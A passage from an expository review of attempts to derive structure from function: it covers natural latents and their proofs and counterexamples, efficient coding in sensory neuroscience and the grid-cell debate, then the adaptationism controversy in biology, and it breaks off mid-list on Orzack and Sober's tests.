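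Lang summarized the theorem, in a way he called uncharitable, as follows: to predict M₀ from Mₙ, one needs only the probabilities that Mₙ gives for M₀, and these probabilities stop changing in the long run. The theorem doesn't show how to find the conserved quantities or guarantee that there are only a few. For example, a computer that checks for errors can copy a file thousands of times without losing a bit, so the "summary" that survives is as long as the file. Chan and colleagues therefore objected when Wentworth described the existence of short summaries as more or less proved, and Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited.

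They also objected that the theorem concerns infinite distances, while most useful concepts apply at finite distances. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase all trace of that speed before it reached another galaxy. Wentworth agreed that the theory had to cover finite cases.

### Natural latents

The Telephone Theorem also requires a chain of messages. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) starts instead from an unordered collection, such as the genomes of many members of a species. The procedure removes one genome at random, replaces it with a new one drawn from the probability distribution conditional on the others, and repeats this many times. This preserves the sequences that nearly all the genomes share but loses any mutation found in only one.

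The current version of the theory keeps the idea that a good summary describes something recorded in several places. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent Λ over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, by two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)·P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** one can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B.

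Suppose two newspapers print the same weather forecast and otherwise have nothing in common. The forecast is a natural latent. The full text of the first newspaper satisfies mediation, but it isn't a natural latent because it can't be recovered from the second. Either newspaper shows whether the forecast mentions rain, but that fact alone doesn't satisfy mediation, because the two also agree about the temperature.

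Most real cases are approximate. In one example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the coin is flipped 2,000 times, and X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of the sequence. Mediation by the bias is exact, because once the bias is known, the first thousand flips give no further information about the rest. Redundancy is approximate, because each half gives only an estimate of the bias. Each estimate has a standard error of at most 0.016, so the two nearly agree.

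The approximation is rougher than this may suggest. No finite number of flips can reveal a bias exactly, so under the strict definition the latent has to be something like a rounded bias. If we round to the nearest tenth, someone who sees only half of the flips still has about a third of a bit of uncertainty about the rounded value. The two halves share about 3.9 bits of information, and the rounded value fails to account for nearly one of them. Finer rounding reduces this unexplained information but increases the uncertainty about the rounded value.

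Using the exact number of heads instead of the bias would be a mistake, because knowing the total makes the halves depend on each other. If there were 1,200 heads in total and 610 in the first half, there must have been 590 in the second. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, makes this point about rolls of a die and warns that the subtlest mistakes with natural latents tend to be of this kind. It also notes that a natural latent may not exist. Two flips of the coin match two thirds of the time, but one flip reveals too little about the bias to satisfy redundancy.

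### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, whose concepts may be completely different. They assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between the two parts with a latent that satisfies mediation. Then:

*Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such latent Bob uses, if and only if Alice's latent is natural.*

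The exact version has a short proof. If Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂) and always get the same answer. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of itself can have only one value, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ can't learn any more from it about X₂. He could equally use X₂. Alice's latent is a function of each of these only if she can work it out from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is also natural, the two latents are functions of each other, so they are the same concept under different labels.

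Small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the conclusion. If Bob's latent fails mediation by ε_med bits and either part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Alice's. This bound doesn't require Alice's latent to satisfy mediation. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, one latent is the coin's bias and the other is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first thousand flips. The second thousand nearly always gives the same answer, except when the coin is close to fair, so ε_red is only 0.058 bits. Mediation by the bias is exact, so the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. With more than two parts the bound grows with their number, which is why it helps to group the flips into two large halves.

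However, the theorem guarantees only that Alice's concept is a function of what Bob knows, not that Bob has ever derived it. If he has memorised the first thousand flips but never thought about bias or majorities, her concept is still a function of what he knows.

The theorem also isn't a selection theorem, because it doesn't derive its conditions from evolution or training. It assumes that the agents make the same predictions, divide the world into the same two parts and use latents that satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell offer only intuitions about whether minds will converge. They expect natural latents in systems that must predict one thing from another through a narrow channel, and in systems whose reasoning must still work if any single input is lost.

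The Gooder Regulator theorem can make the first of these intuitions exact in an ideal case. If an optimal agent with the smallest possible memory sees X₁ and then faces varied tasks that depend on X₂, its memory distinguishes two values of X₁ exactly when they imply different probabilities for X₂. When there is an exact natural latent, those probabilities depend only on the latent's value. Different values of the latent also give different probabilities, because the value can always be determined from X₂. So the memory must hold the natural latent and nothing else about X₁, and any two such agents remember the same thing, whatever they are made of. This is a small selection theorem for convergence, but it requires the Gooder Regulator theorem's demanding conditions, and exact natural latents are rare.

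### The resampling claim and its counterexamples

Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser version of redundancy, in which X₁ and X₂ must give the same information about the latent but needn't determine it. They wanted to prove that wherever a loose natural latent exists, a strict one exists too. One step in their proof replaced the latent with a *resampled* one, drawn at random from P(Λ | X₁), its distribution given X₁ alone. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, published in August 2025, they argued that the resampled latent would still be approximately redundant, with an error at most nine times the original's.

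Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a mistake in the proof and counterexamples to the claim. The proof scaled down all the errors to make a simple geometric approximation accurate. But the scaling shrank the probabilities along with the differences between them, so the relative differences stayed the same and the approximation never improved.

The claim fails in a simple case. Suppose two alarms are almost always silent. With probability c only the first sounds, and with probability c both do. Let the latent be whether the second alarm sounds. The second alarm determines the latent exactly. The first alarm sounds with probability 2c and leaves one bit of uncertainty about the latent when it does, so the average error is 2c bits.

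Resampling the latent from the first alarm alone gives "no" if that alarm is silent and the result of a fair coin toss if it sounds. Sometimes the toss will give "yes" while the second alarm is silent, which would have seemed almost impossible to someone who knew only about that silence. Wentworth and Lorell measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with the logarithm of such improbabilities. If c is one in a million, the new error is about five times the old one. If c is one in a trillion, it is about ten times the old one, which exceeds the claimed limit, and the ratio keeps growing as c shrinks.

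Gillen and Harwood's counterexamples also put almost all the probability on one outcome, and in one of them the ratio goes to infinity, so no looser bound of the same form can be true. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their numerical tests and taken them for rounding errors. While checking the counterexamples, they wrote that they were more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

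The damage now looks smaller. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't use resampling, so it still stands. Wentworth and Lorell also proved, as a replacement lemma, that forcing a distribution to satisfy both redundancy conditions, one after the other, causes no more error than the sum of the errors from forcing each separately. A week's search found no loose natural latent without a comparably accurate strict one, and the strict version's error was never more than twice the loose one's. In October 2025 Lorell proved that resampling approximately preserves both redundancy and mediation if one measures error by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds one bit. But he wasn't sure this was the right measure, and the result doesn't by itself turn a loose latent into a strict one.

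### Codes and coordinates

Other objections by Chan and colleagues also apply to natural latents. One is that the theorems measure information but not how a mind encodes it. An encrypted file contains the same information as the original, but nobody can use it without the key. Two minds could therefore have the same concept according to the theorem and still be unable to understand each other. Similarly, the theorem can't distinguish the robot with the dial from the robot with the switches. Wentworth agreed with this objection and said encoding had become his main line of work.

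A later reviewer of the critique added that a claim about what all minds learn has to consider what they *can* learn with limited data and computing power. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are long random strings of bits that are independent except that, at the same secret set of positions, both contain an odd number of ones or both contain an even number. This shared subset parity is an exact natural latent. But if the secret set is large, gradient descent would probably never find it, for the same reasons it fails on ordinary parity problems. A selection theorem for concepts would have to exclude natural latents that the learning process can't find.

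Another objection is that whether information is redundant depends on how a system is divided into parts. If two particles wander around a large room close together, the position of either shows roughly where the other is, so the two positions contain redundant information. But a physicist could equally describe the same pair by the position of its centre and the gap between the particles, and these two quantities may contain no information about each other.

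Wentworth replied that physics favours one description. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to divide the world into patches of space and time, and to avoid variables that mix distant patches. How one describes the inside of each patch doesn't matter. Jenner was not persuaded, since physicists often find it reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Locality does seem a good reason to prefer some divisions, especially for animals whose senses respond to nearby things. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have agreed on a division, so any proof that they will agree would have to include an argument from locality.

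Chan and colleagues were also worried that nobody had run a major experiment on the hypothesis, almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test it. Wentworth answered that he had done some simple checks on small image-recognition networks. He was still working out the details of the theory and thought it was hard to know whether an experiment on them would measure the right thing.

### A shared world or shared data

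There is informal evidence that different minds converge on similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. They also cite findings that separately trained neural networks have similar internal representations, including some that people can recognise.

Margot Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, accepts the mathematics of natural latents and the finding that networks converge, but disputes the conclusion that they are discovering the objective structure of the world. She argues that even the gas requires choices by an observer. To define its entropy, for example, physicists must divide the molecules' possible states into cells, and the physics doesn't determine how. This objection seems weaker than she suggests, because the summary in Wentworth's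 example consists of energy, number of molecules and volume, which stay the same however the cells are drawn. Her stronger argument is that the gas is an unusually favourable case, and that physics as a whole consists of theories that suit different scales and don't always fit together smoothly.

She attributes the convergence to the networks' similar training data. People took the photographs, with cameras designed for human eyes, and people wrote the text about things that interested them. Networks trained on such data would probably share human concepts even if many other good summaries of the world were possible. A system trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics or on protein folding might develop concepts with no human counterpart.

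The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the same observations, but Stakenborg argues that minds with different senses, instruments or interests may not observe the same things. If so, the theorem doesn't apply to them, though that doesn't make it false.

One reader replied that shared data can't be the whole explanation. The reader had trained a system on which things occur close together in time, and shuffling the order removed 95% of the signal, so the system had learned something about sequence. The same method also worked on data about gene activity, which is far from human conversation. A system that could memorise its training texts learned nothing that transferred to new ones, while one with too much text to memorise formed concepts that did. This supports the intuition that narrow channels favour general concepts, but it doesn't show that two different systems would form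 the same concepts. To test that, researchers could train systems on observations of the same part of the world from very different instruments, and check whether one system's summaries can be computed from the other's.

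## Efficient coding: predicting the structure of nervous systems from optimality

A version of that test already exists in nature, because many species see the same world through very different eyes. Since the middle of the twentieth century, neuroscientists have tried to work out the structure of sensory systems from what animals use them for. This is the longest-running attempt to derive the design of an evolved information processor from its purpose.

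Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, pointed out that a wing would be baffling to anyone who didn't know that birds fly. He thought physiologists were in much the same position, because they had collected many facts about the nerve cells that relay signals from the sense organs without knowing what the cells were for. He considered three answers. The cells might detect stimuli that call for a particular response, such as the small moving objects that a frog snaps at. They might be filters that other parts of the brain adjust. Or they might recode messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Barlow gave most space to the last idea, which grew into the *efficient coding* hypothesis that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural stimuli as their limits allow.

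The redundancy of a message is 1 − H/C, where H is the information it carries and C is the most the channel could carry. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, illustrates this with written English. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry 4.76 bits per character. But some letters are much more common than others, and the probability of each letter depends on those before it, so English carries only about 1.4 bits per character and is about 70% redundant.

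Barlow's simplest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Each fibre either fires an impulse in a given interval or doesn't, and impulses are costly. Suppose B rarely fires without A:

| Input | Share of intervals | Cheapest output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | Neither |
| A alone | 10% | X alone |
| A and B | 9% | Y alone |
| B alone | 1% | X and Y |

The inputs use 29 impulses per 100 intervals and the outputs use only 21, but the outputs still determine every input exactly. X now fires whenever A and B differ, so its activity no longer matches either input fibre's. Barlow predicted that real neurons would likewise respond to rather complex features, that common stimuli would produce few impulses, and that the code would change if different stimuli became common.

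Later researchers turned this into a general method. They assume an objective and some constraints, measure or model the statistics of natural stimuli, derive the best code, and compare it with real neurons. This has the form of a selection theorem, with the objective as the criterion and natural stimuli as the environments, but it doesn't specify the process that does the optimising. According to *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory*, neuroscientists typically think of this optimisation as happening during an animal's development or as the statistics of its environment change. Learning and adaptation may therefore produce some of the structure that a selection theorem would attribute to evolution.

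### Response levels in the eye of a fly

Suppose a neuron has four response levels that the rest of the brain can tell apart, and noise is negligible. If p is the share of time the neuron spends at each level, its response carries −Σ p·log₂ p bits. Using all four levels equally often gives 2 bits. Using them 70, 10, 10 and 10% of the time gives about 1.36 bits, so the neuron wastes nearly a third of its capacity.

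Now let the neuron respond to contrast, the difference between the light at one point and the average, as a fraction of the average. To use its levels equally, it must switch levels at the three contrasts that divide natural contrasts into four equally common groups. The switches will be close together where contrasts are common and far apart where they are rare. With very many levels, they merge into a smooth curve:

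response to contrast c = maximum response × share of natural contrasts below c.

Laughlin's *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity* (1981) tested this on blowflies. According to Atick, Laughlin derived the predicted curve from contrasts he measured in horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation. He then recorded from the large monopolar cells, neurons in the fly's eye that respond to contrast, while suddenly brightening or dimming a steady light. The average responses lay close to the curve. The result is impressive because the prediction came from measurements of vegetation, not of the neurons.

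This prediction depends on taking information as the objective. Suppose the objective is instead for the rest of the brain to estimate the contrast as accurately as possible, measured by the average squared error. If the noise is small and equal at all response levels, the error at each contrast is proportional to 1/slope², and the best slope is proportional to the cube root of how common the contrast is. A contrast eight times as common as another should then get twice the slope, whereas the information objective gives it eight times the slope. Both objectives predict an S-shaped curve if middling contrasts are the most common, so distinguishing them requires fairly precise data. Accurate estimation is a serious alternative. *Bayesian efficient coding* describes a second tradition, the Bayesian brain hypothesis, in which the brain's goal is to work out the probabilities of different states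 of the environment.

### Filters in the retina and the cortex

Neighbouring points in natural scenes usually have similar brightness, so neighbouring photoreceptors largely repeat each other. Atick and Norman Redlich asked what the retina should do about this. One can describe an image as a sum of light and dark stripes of different widths. Its power at a frequency of f stripes per degree of vision is roughly proportional to 1/f², meaning that coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones. The output has no correlations between points when its power is equal at all frequencies. If K(f) is the amount by which the retina amplifies frequency f, this requires

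K(f)² × 1/f² = constant, so K(f) is proportional to f.

Stripes at four cycles per degree should get four times as much amplification as stripes at one cycle per degree.

But photons arrive at random, and this noise is about equally strong at all frequencies. The signal is weakest in the finest detail, so there the filter would mostly amplify noise. Atick and Redlich therefore combined it with a second filter that blurs the image slightly. The combined filter's sensitivity rises with frequency to a peak, then falls. A neuron with this filter responds to light in the centre of a small region and is inhibited by light in the surrounding ring. Many ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain, have this arrangement. Noise is a bigger problem in dim light, so the theory predicts more blurring and a weaker inhibitory ring there.

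Atick compared the predictions with measurements of how well people see striped patterns at light levels ten times apart, and found good agreement. He calls this a parameter-free prediction, which slightly overstates it, because the calculation needs constants for the eye's optics and for noise, and Atick acknowledges that it isn't clear what principle determines the blurring. But none of the constants depends on the light level, so one set accounts for the curves at all the different light levels.

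Comparing species provides a further test. Macaques' red and green photoreceptors have peak sensitivities about 30 nanometres apart, while in goldfish the gap is about 90, so the two signals overlap more in macaques. The most common ganglion cells in primates take mainly one colour from the centre of their receptive fields and the other from the surround. Goldfish have cells that compare red with green in both the centre and the surround. Atick attributes this difference in coding to the difference in overlap, and the difference in overlap to macaques living in forests and goldfish living under water. If this is right, the same principle yields different structures in different environments, as a selection theorem should.

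Removing correlations between pairs of points leaves more complex regularities, such as edges. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried a different objective for the visual cortex, *sparseness*, which means that each neuron is nearly silent most of the time and occasionally responds strongly. Their program represented small patches of natural photographs as sums of patterns φᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and adjusted both to minimise

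(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ·Σ S(aᵢ),

where S is a penalty for activity and λ sets its weight. The resulting patterns were short stripes, each with its own position, width and orientation. They closely resembled the stimuli that best excite simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex. Nobody had told the program to look for edges.

The match is incomplete. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021) point out in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* that a significant fraction of real cells differ from the sparsest possible filters. Adding a preference for compact filters produces rounder, less sparse ones. This constraint might explain the difference, but it might also be an ad hoc fix that researchers would not have thought of if the first prediction had succeeded.

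### From codes to anatomy

One of the clearest predictions of anatomy is older than the efficient coding hypothesis. Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, recounts how Barlow derived the size of the lenses in insects' compound eyes in 1952. If lenses of width d cover a head of radius R, each lens takes in an angle of about d/R. Smaller lenses therefore divide the scene more finely. But light of wavelength λ spreads as it passes through a small opening, which blurs the image by an angle of about λ/d. The best compromise is where the two angles are equal:

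d = √(λR).

For green light and a head with a radius of 1 millimetre, the formula gives lenses about 22 micrometres wide. A head four times as large should have lenses twice as wide. Barlow measured insects of many species in a Cambridge museum and found that lens size grew with the square root of head size. The formula assumes that sharpness is what matters, so it should fail for insects active in dim light, which need larger lenses to catch enough photons. Bialek reports that this prediction also roughly holds.

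Efficient coding makes similar predictions about the retina. Some ganglion cells, called ON cells, respond when light increases, while others, called OFF cells, respond when it decreases. According to *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), requiring the retina to send its information with as few impulses as possible explains both this division and why OFF cells are often smaller and more numerous. Each cell responds to a small region of the scene, and the same requirement predicts that the centres of the ON cells' regions lie farther from those of the OFF cells' regions than they would by chance. Recordings of the cells' responses to light match this prediction.

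The arrangement of photoreceptors is harder to predict from optimality. Insects have a nearly perfect lattice, while the human retina looks disordered. In *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025), Bialek and several collaborators calculated how much information 1,141 receptors would capture from natural scenes in different arrangements. The lattice was best, but scattering the receptors at random reduced the information captured by only a few per cent over a wide range of conditions. They describe the space of near-optimal arrangements as enormous. We can therefore infer almost nothing about where an eye's receptors are from the fact that it captures nearly all the information it could.

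The same group found that, near the optimum, changing some combinations of parameters harms performance far more than changing others, in systems as different as fly embryos, a crab's nerve circuit and artificial networks. If the loss curves 10,000 times less along one combination than along another, the first can vary 100 times as far for the same loss. An image classifier trained on random labels lacked this pattern, so not every complex system has it. Bialek concludes that variation between animals is no evidence against optimality. That seems right, but the pattern also weakens the inference that a selection theorem needs, because a system can perform nearly as well as possible without having the structure of the best design.

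### How close to the optimum

One can still check whether performance is near its limit. A fly has a motion-sensitive neuron called H1. From a single H1 response, an observer can distinguish a 0.12° movement of the scene from a 0.24° movement about three quarters of the time, even though the spacing between the fly's photoreceptors is about ten times the difference between those movements. Bialek calculates that for the first 30 milliseconds, the neuron's performance is within a factor of two of the limit set by photoreceptor noise.

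Flies seem to calculate motion by a method that looks far from optimal but may be a good way to handle noise. In a rigidly moving scene, dividing the rate at which brightness changes over time by the rate at which it changes across space gives the exact speed. Insects appear to multiply signals from neighbouring points instead, so doubling the contrast quadruples the estimated speed. But dividing by a small, noisy number produces huge errors. To find the best method for natural scenes, Bialek's colleagues carried a camera with 187 pixels, arranged like a fly's eye, through the woods while sensors recorded its rotation. For most of the signals they encountered, the best estimate behaved like the insects' multiplication. The researchers have yet to compare the full prediction with the fly's neurons in detail.

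We should expect some systems to fall short of the physical limit, because harmful mutations keep arising, adaptation may be unfinished, and a better sense organ may use too much energy. The receptors that let people detect single photons are among the most metabolically active cells in the body, and Bialek says that nobody knows how to weigh this energy use against the benefit. *E. coli* captures much less information than reaches its receptors, so a good sensory system need not be near the physical limit. Bialek treats Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's general criticism of adaptive explanations as a caution to calculate honestly.

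Such calculations leave room for adjustment. Młynarski and colleagues complain that researchers often tune a constraint by hand until the predicted code looks like the data, which can amount to overfitting. Their own method starts with a utility U(θ) for each setting θ of a system's parameters and defines a family of probability distributions:

P(θ) is proportional to e^(βU(θ)).

When β is 0, all settings are equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best ones. Researchers then use Bayesian updating to find out which values of β make the observed neurons likely, and estimate any unknown constraints in the same calculation. To make β easier to interpret, Młynarski and colleagues convert it to a *normalised utility*:

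(average utility at that β − average utility at random) / (best utility − average utility at random).

A normalised utility of 0 means the system does no better than random settings, and 1 means it is optimal. If random settings average 2, the best setting scores 10 and the system's estimated average is 8, its normalised utility is 0.75.

They applied this to three systems. For 250 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, they first compared each cell's filter with a million random ones. 204 cells scored higher on the sparseness objective than at least 95% of the random filters. The average normalised utility of the whole group was 0.69, but it varied widely between cells. A group of 135 scored 0.94, another of 95 scored 0.52, and the remaining 20 scored about 0. Those 20 may serve some other purpose, or they may help the whole population to represent images even though they aren't sparse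 individually.

The second system was 117 ganglion cells from rats. The objective was *predictive coding*, in which a cell signals the difference between the current stimulus and a prediction from the recent past. The cells scored 0.85 when the researchers took each cell's timescale from the data as a constraint, and 0.74 when they compared them with the best filter of any timescale. On a different objective, transmitting as much information as possible about the stimulus at each instant, the cells scored worse than random. Both objectives are reasonable versions of efficient coding, so a test of whether the retina is efficient has to specify which one it means.

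In the third system, the worm *C. elegans*, the method tested whether neurons lie where they minimise a penalty on the length of their connections to muscles and sense organs. The scores were above 0.9. But the theory hadn't specified how steeply the penalty rises with distance. The researchers estimated exponents of 1.6 and 1.9 for these connections, and about 0.5 for connections between neurons.

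The framework makes such choices visible and penalises them less arbitrarily than tuning by eye, but it can't remove them. In the example above, restricting the comparison to plausible designs that average 6 would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.5, even though the system would be the same. Młynarski and colleagues warn that the more flexible the utility function, the easier it is to claim optimality.

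### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells show how hard it can be to identify an objective from a structure. A foraging rat can keep track of its position without landmarks and return home in a roughly straight line, an ability called *path integration*. In a part of its brain that may perform this computation, each grid cell fires whenever the rat is at any corner of an imaginary grid of triangles covering the ground. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes a network that tracks position from velocity and heading and has units with this firing pattern, but the network was designed to work that way. Other researchers wanted to know whether a network trained to track position would develop grid cells without having them built in, since this would suggest that the task explains them.

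*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of such theories, describes mixed early results. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained networks on path integration and found grids, but these were often square. Another group's network had somewhat grid-like units, but critics thought they were no more grid-like than smoothed noise. Ben Sorscher and colleagues had more success training networks to predict the activity of *place cells*, neurons that each fire in a particular location. Their networks developed triangular grids that all had the same spacing and orientation.

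In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete argued that earlier researchers had unintentionally built the grids into the training target, and that the task itself did not produce them. When they varied the details of training, networks usually learned path integration without developing grid cells. Grids depended on using simulated place cells with a peak of activity surrounded by a ring where activity dipped below its usual level. This shape comes from subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one, and the modeller sets its dominant spatial scale by choosing the widths of the bumps. Stripes at that scale are the most useful ingredients for reproducing the target, and three sets of stripes at 60° to each other add up to a triangular grid.

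Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory had already specified when grids should appear, and that the critics' results agreed with it. The two sides disagree more about what the simulations explain than about their results. If grids appear only with certain training targets, the explanation needs evidence that real place cells provide such targets, and a network's success at path integration doesn't show that they do.

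In 2023, Mikkel Lepperød and colleagues removed units from a trained network and found that path integration depended on a set of cells other than its grid cells. The same year, Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others trained networks without place-cell targets and obtained several sets of grids with different spacings, as in real brains. So even the leading critics of the earlier models think a suitable objective can produce grid cells. They dispute which objective it is and how much of the result comes from other choices.

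The 2026 review is more optimistic than the 2022 critique. It concludes that optimising an efficient code for position that also supports path integration is enough to produce grid cells. This objective may not be necessary, however, because *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. The review also found that efficient coding alone can produce triangular grids, but the axes of different cells' grids then point in different directions. In models that also perform path integration, the axes line up, as they do within each set of grid cells in the brain. The alignment is therefore better evidence for path integration than the triangular pattern is.

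## Adaptationism: how far selection explains the traits of organisms

Grid cells are one case of a problem biologists have argued about since the nineteenth century: if a structure suits some purpose, how far does the purpose explain the structure? *Adaptationism* is a family of views that give natural selection a leading role in explaining the traits of organisms or in deciding how to study them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, the central text of adaptationism is a 1930 book by Ronald Fisher, in which he treats selection as the only important influence on how traits evolve. Fisher's contemporary Sewall Wright was a pluralist who thought other influences, including chance, also played a substantial part.

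### The spandrels of San Marco

The best-known attack on adaptationism is Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The great dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four rounded arches, which leave a tapering triangular space, or spandrel, wherever two of them meet at a right angle. (Strictly, these are pendentives, as Why Evolution Is True's *its a spandrel sort of* (2009) points out.) Any dome set on four arches leaves four such spaces, whether or not there is anything to put in them. At St Mark's, each space holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below who pours water into the narrow end. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the architect designed the spaces to hold them.

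Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists regularly make the visitor's mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adaptationists divide an organism into traits and explain each as the best design for some function.
2. If a trait clearly isn't the best design, they call it a trade-off, so the whole organism still counts as the best possible compromise.
3. If the evidence contradicts one adaptive explanation, they look for another or assume that one exists.
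4. They accept an explanation once it is plausible and consistent with natural selection.
5. People can nearly always think of another plausible explanation.
6. So no evidence ever counts against the idea that selection designed the trait, and other kinds of explanation never get a chance.

The human chin illustrates the problem with dividing organisms into traits. It looks like a distinct object, but it forms through the interaction of two growth fields in the jaw, so the question of what a chin is for may have no answer.

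For the later steps, Gould and Lewontin use a study of mountain bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model and their mates the first time, but much less later. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while it can still reduce the number of offspring they have. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had just recognised the same dummy, and that Barash should have shown it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. They then proposed that mates are scarcer in that species, so that both results fitted evolutionary theory. This is a fair example of bad practice, but the missing control would have been a good test of Barash's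 explanation, so adaptive explanations can be tested in principle.

Gould and Lewontin agreed that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. They wanted biologists to compare it with alternatives:

- **Chance.** A gene variant can spread or disappear without selection, and sometimes against it.
- **By-products.** Selection on one part of an organism can change another part.
- **Selection without adaptation, or adaptation without selection.** A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread even if the food supply supports no more adults than before. Corals with identical genes can grow into different shapes that suit the local currents.
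- **Several good solutions.** Land snails on windy Bahamian coasts have white, thick, squat shells. There are two ways for a shell to develop whiteness, two for thickness and three for squatness, and all 12 combinations occur.
- **Later use.** An organism may find a use for something that was already there, as the mosaicists did.

The snails show a limit to inferring structure from function. Coastal conditions explain why the shells are white, thick and squat, but not why snails on different islands develop them differently.

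### What the defenders replied

Queller (1995) called the paper a polemic whose arguments others had already answered. John Maynard Smith gave one of the main answers, arguing that an optimality model tests particular assumptions about a trait, not whether nature optimises in general.

W. D. Hamilton's 1967 model of parasitic wasps shows what he meant. Suppose n mothers lay their eggs in the same place, and their offspring mate there before the daughters fly off. In the simplest version, the stable share of sons is

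(n − 1) / 2n.

The predicted proportion of sons is 25% for two mothers and approaches 50% for many. It is zero for a lone mother, because her sons compete only with one another to mate with their sisters, though in practice she needs a few sons to mate with her daughters. If two mothers produced 35% sons, a modeller would ask whether some males mate elsewhere, or whether each mother behaves as if more than two were present. In 1990, Geoff Parker and Maynard Smith defended using models this way to find out what constrains evolution.

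This is a good answer if someone then watches the males to see where they mate. If the modeller just changes an assumption until the numbers match, Gould and Lewontin's complaint still applies. Maynard Smith also conceded that the method would be useless if organisms weren't fairly well adapted.

Genetics can prevent a population from reaching an optimum, but Parker and Maynard Smith expected new mutations to remove such obstacles eventually. Later mathematical work supports this, provided that the right mutations appear and the environment stays stable long enough. How often both conditions hold is an empirical question.

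In his 1983 reply to Gould and Lewontin, Ernst Mayr defended adaptationism by its results, arguing that physiologists had made progress for centuries by asking what organs are for. He also claimed that their alternatives all depended on selection in the end, which is plainly wrong about chance. On the other alternatives, Novick observes in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that Mayr's reply is sensible if the only question is how adaptations arise, but Gould and Lewontin thought by-products and constraints were worth explaining in their own right.

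Daniel Dennett argued that biology needs adaptationist thinking, and that apparently bad designs have repeatedly turned out to be clever. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) compares the first claim to Kant's statement in 1790, less than seventy years before Darwin published his theory, that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by natural laws without design.

### Three kinds of adaptationism

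Godfrey-Smith argued that the two sides were often talking past each other, because the word covers three claims:

- **Empirical adaptationism:** selection is so powerful, and meets so few constraints, that it is usually enough to predict and explain how organisms evolve.
- **Explanatory adaptationism:** the apparent design of organisms is the most important thing for biology to explain, and selection explains it.
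- **Methodological adaptationism:** the best way to study organisms is to look for good design.

One could accept any of these alone. A purely empirical adaptationist, for example, might believe that selection shaped nearly every trait, but see no reason to rank biological questions by importance, and think that a careful researcher should rule out other explanations before appealing to selection.

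Godfrey-Smith illustrates explanatory adaptationism with Richard Dawkins's response to the neutral theory, which holds that most genetic variation at the molecular level is due to mutation and chance. Dawkins could accept this because even if selection explained only 1% of molecular change, that 1% could include everything that makes an eye work. Godfrey-Smith thinks this position owes more to philosophy than to biology. Apparent design matters a great deal to arguments about religion, but Motoo Kimura, who proposed the neutral theory, could reasonably reply that biologists should also want the truth about neutral genes.

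Someone who doubts both claims might still look for good design first, because departures from the predicted optimum can reveal constraints that are otherwise hard to notice.

Novick accepts that the claims are logically separate but argues that, in practice, the other two rely on the explanatory one. A biologist who studies how development determines which variants are available can agree with an adaptationist that selection always picks the best of them. They disagree only if the adaptationist adds that selection among variants is the question that matters most. This seems right about the historical dispute. But inferring an organism's structure from its function requires the empirical claim to be true of that structure, whichever question matters most.

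### Testing whether selection is enough

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, proposed a way to test the empirical claim. They distinguish three statements about a trait:

- **U:** selection played some role in its evolution.
- **I:** selection was an important cause.
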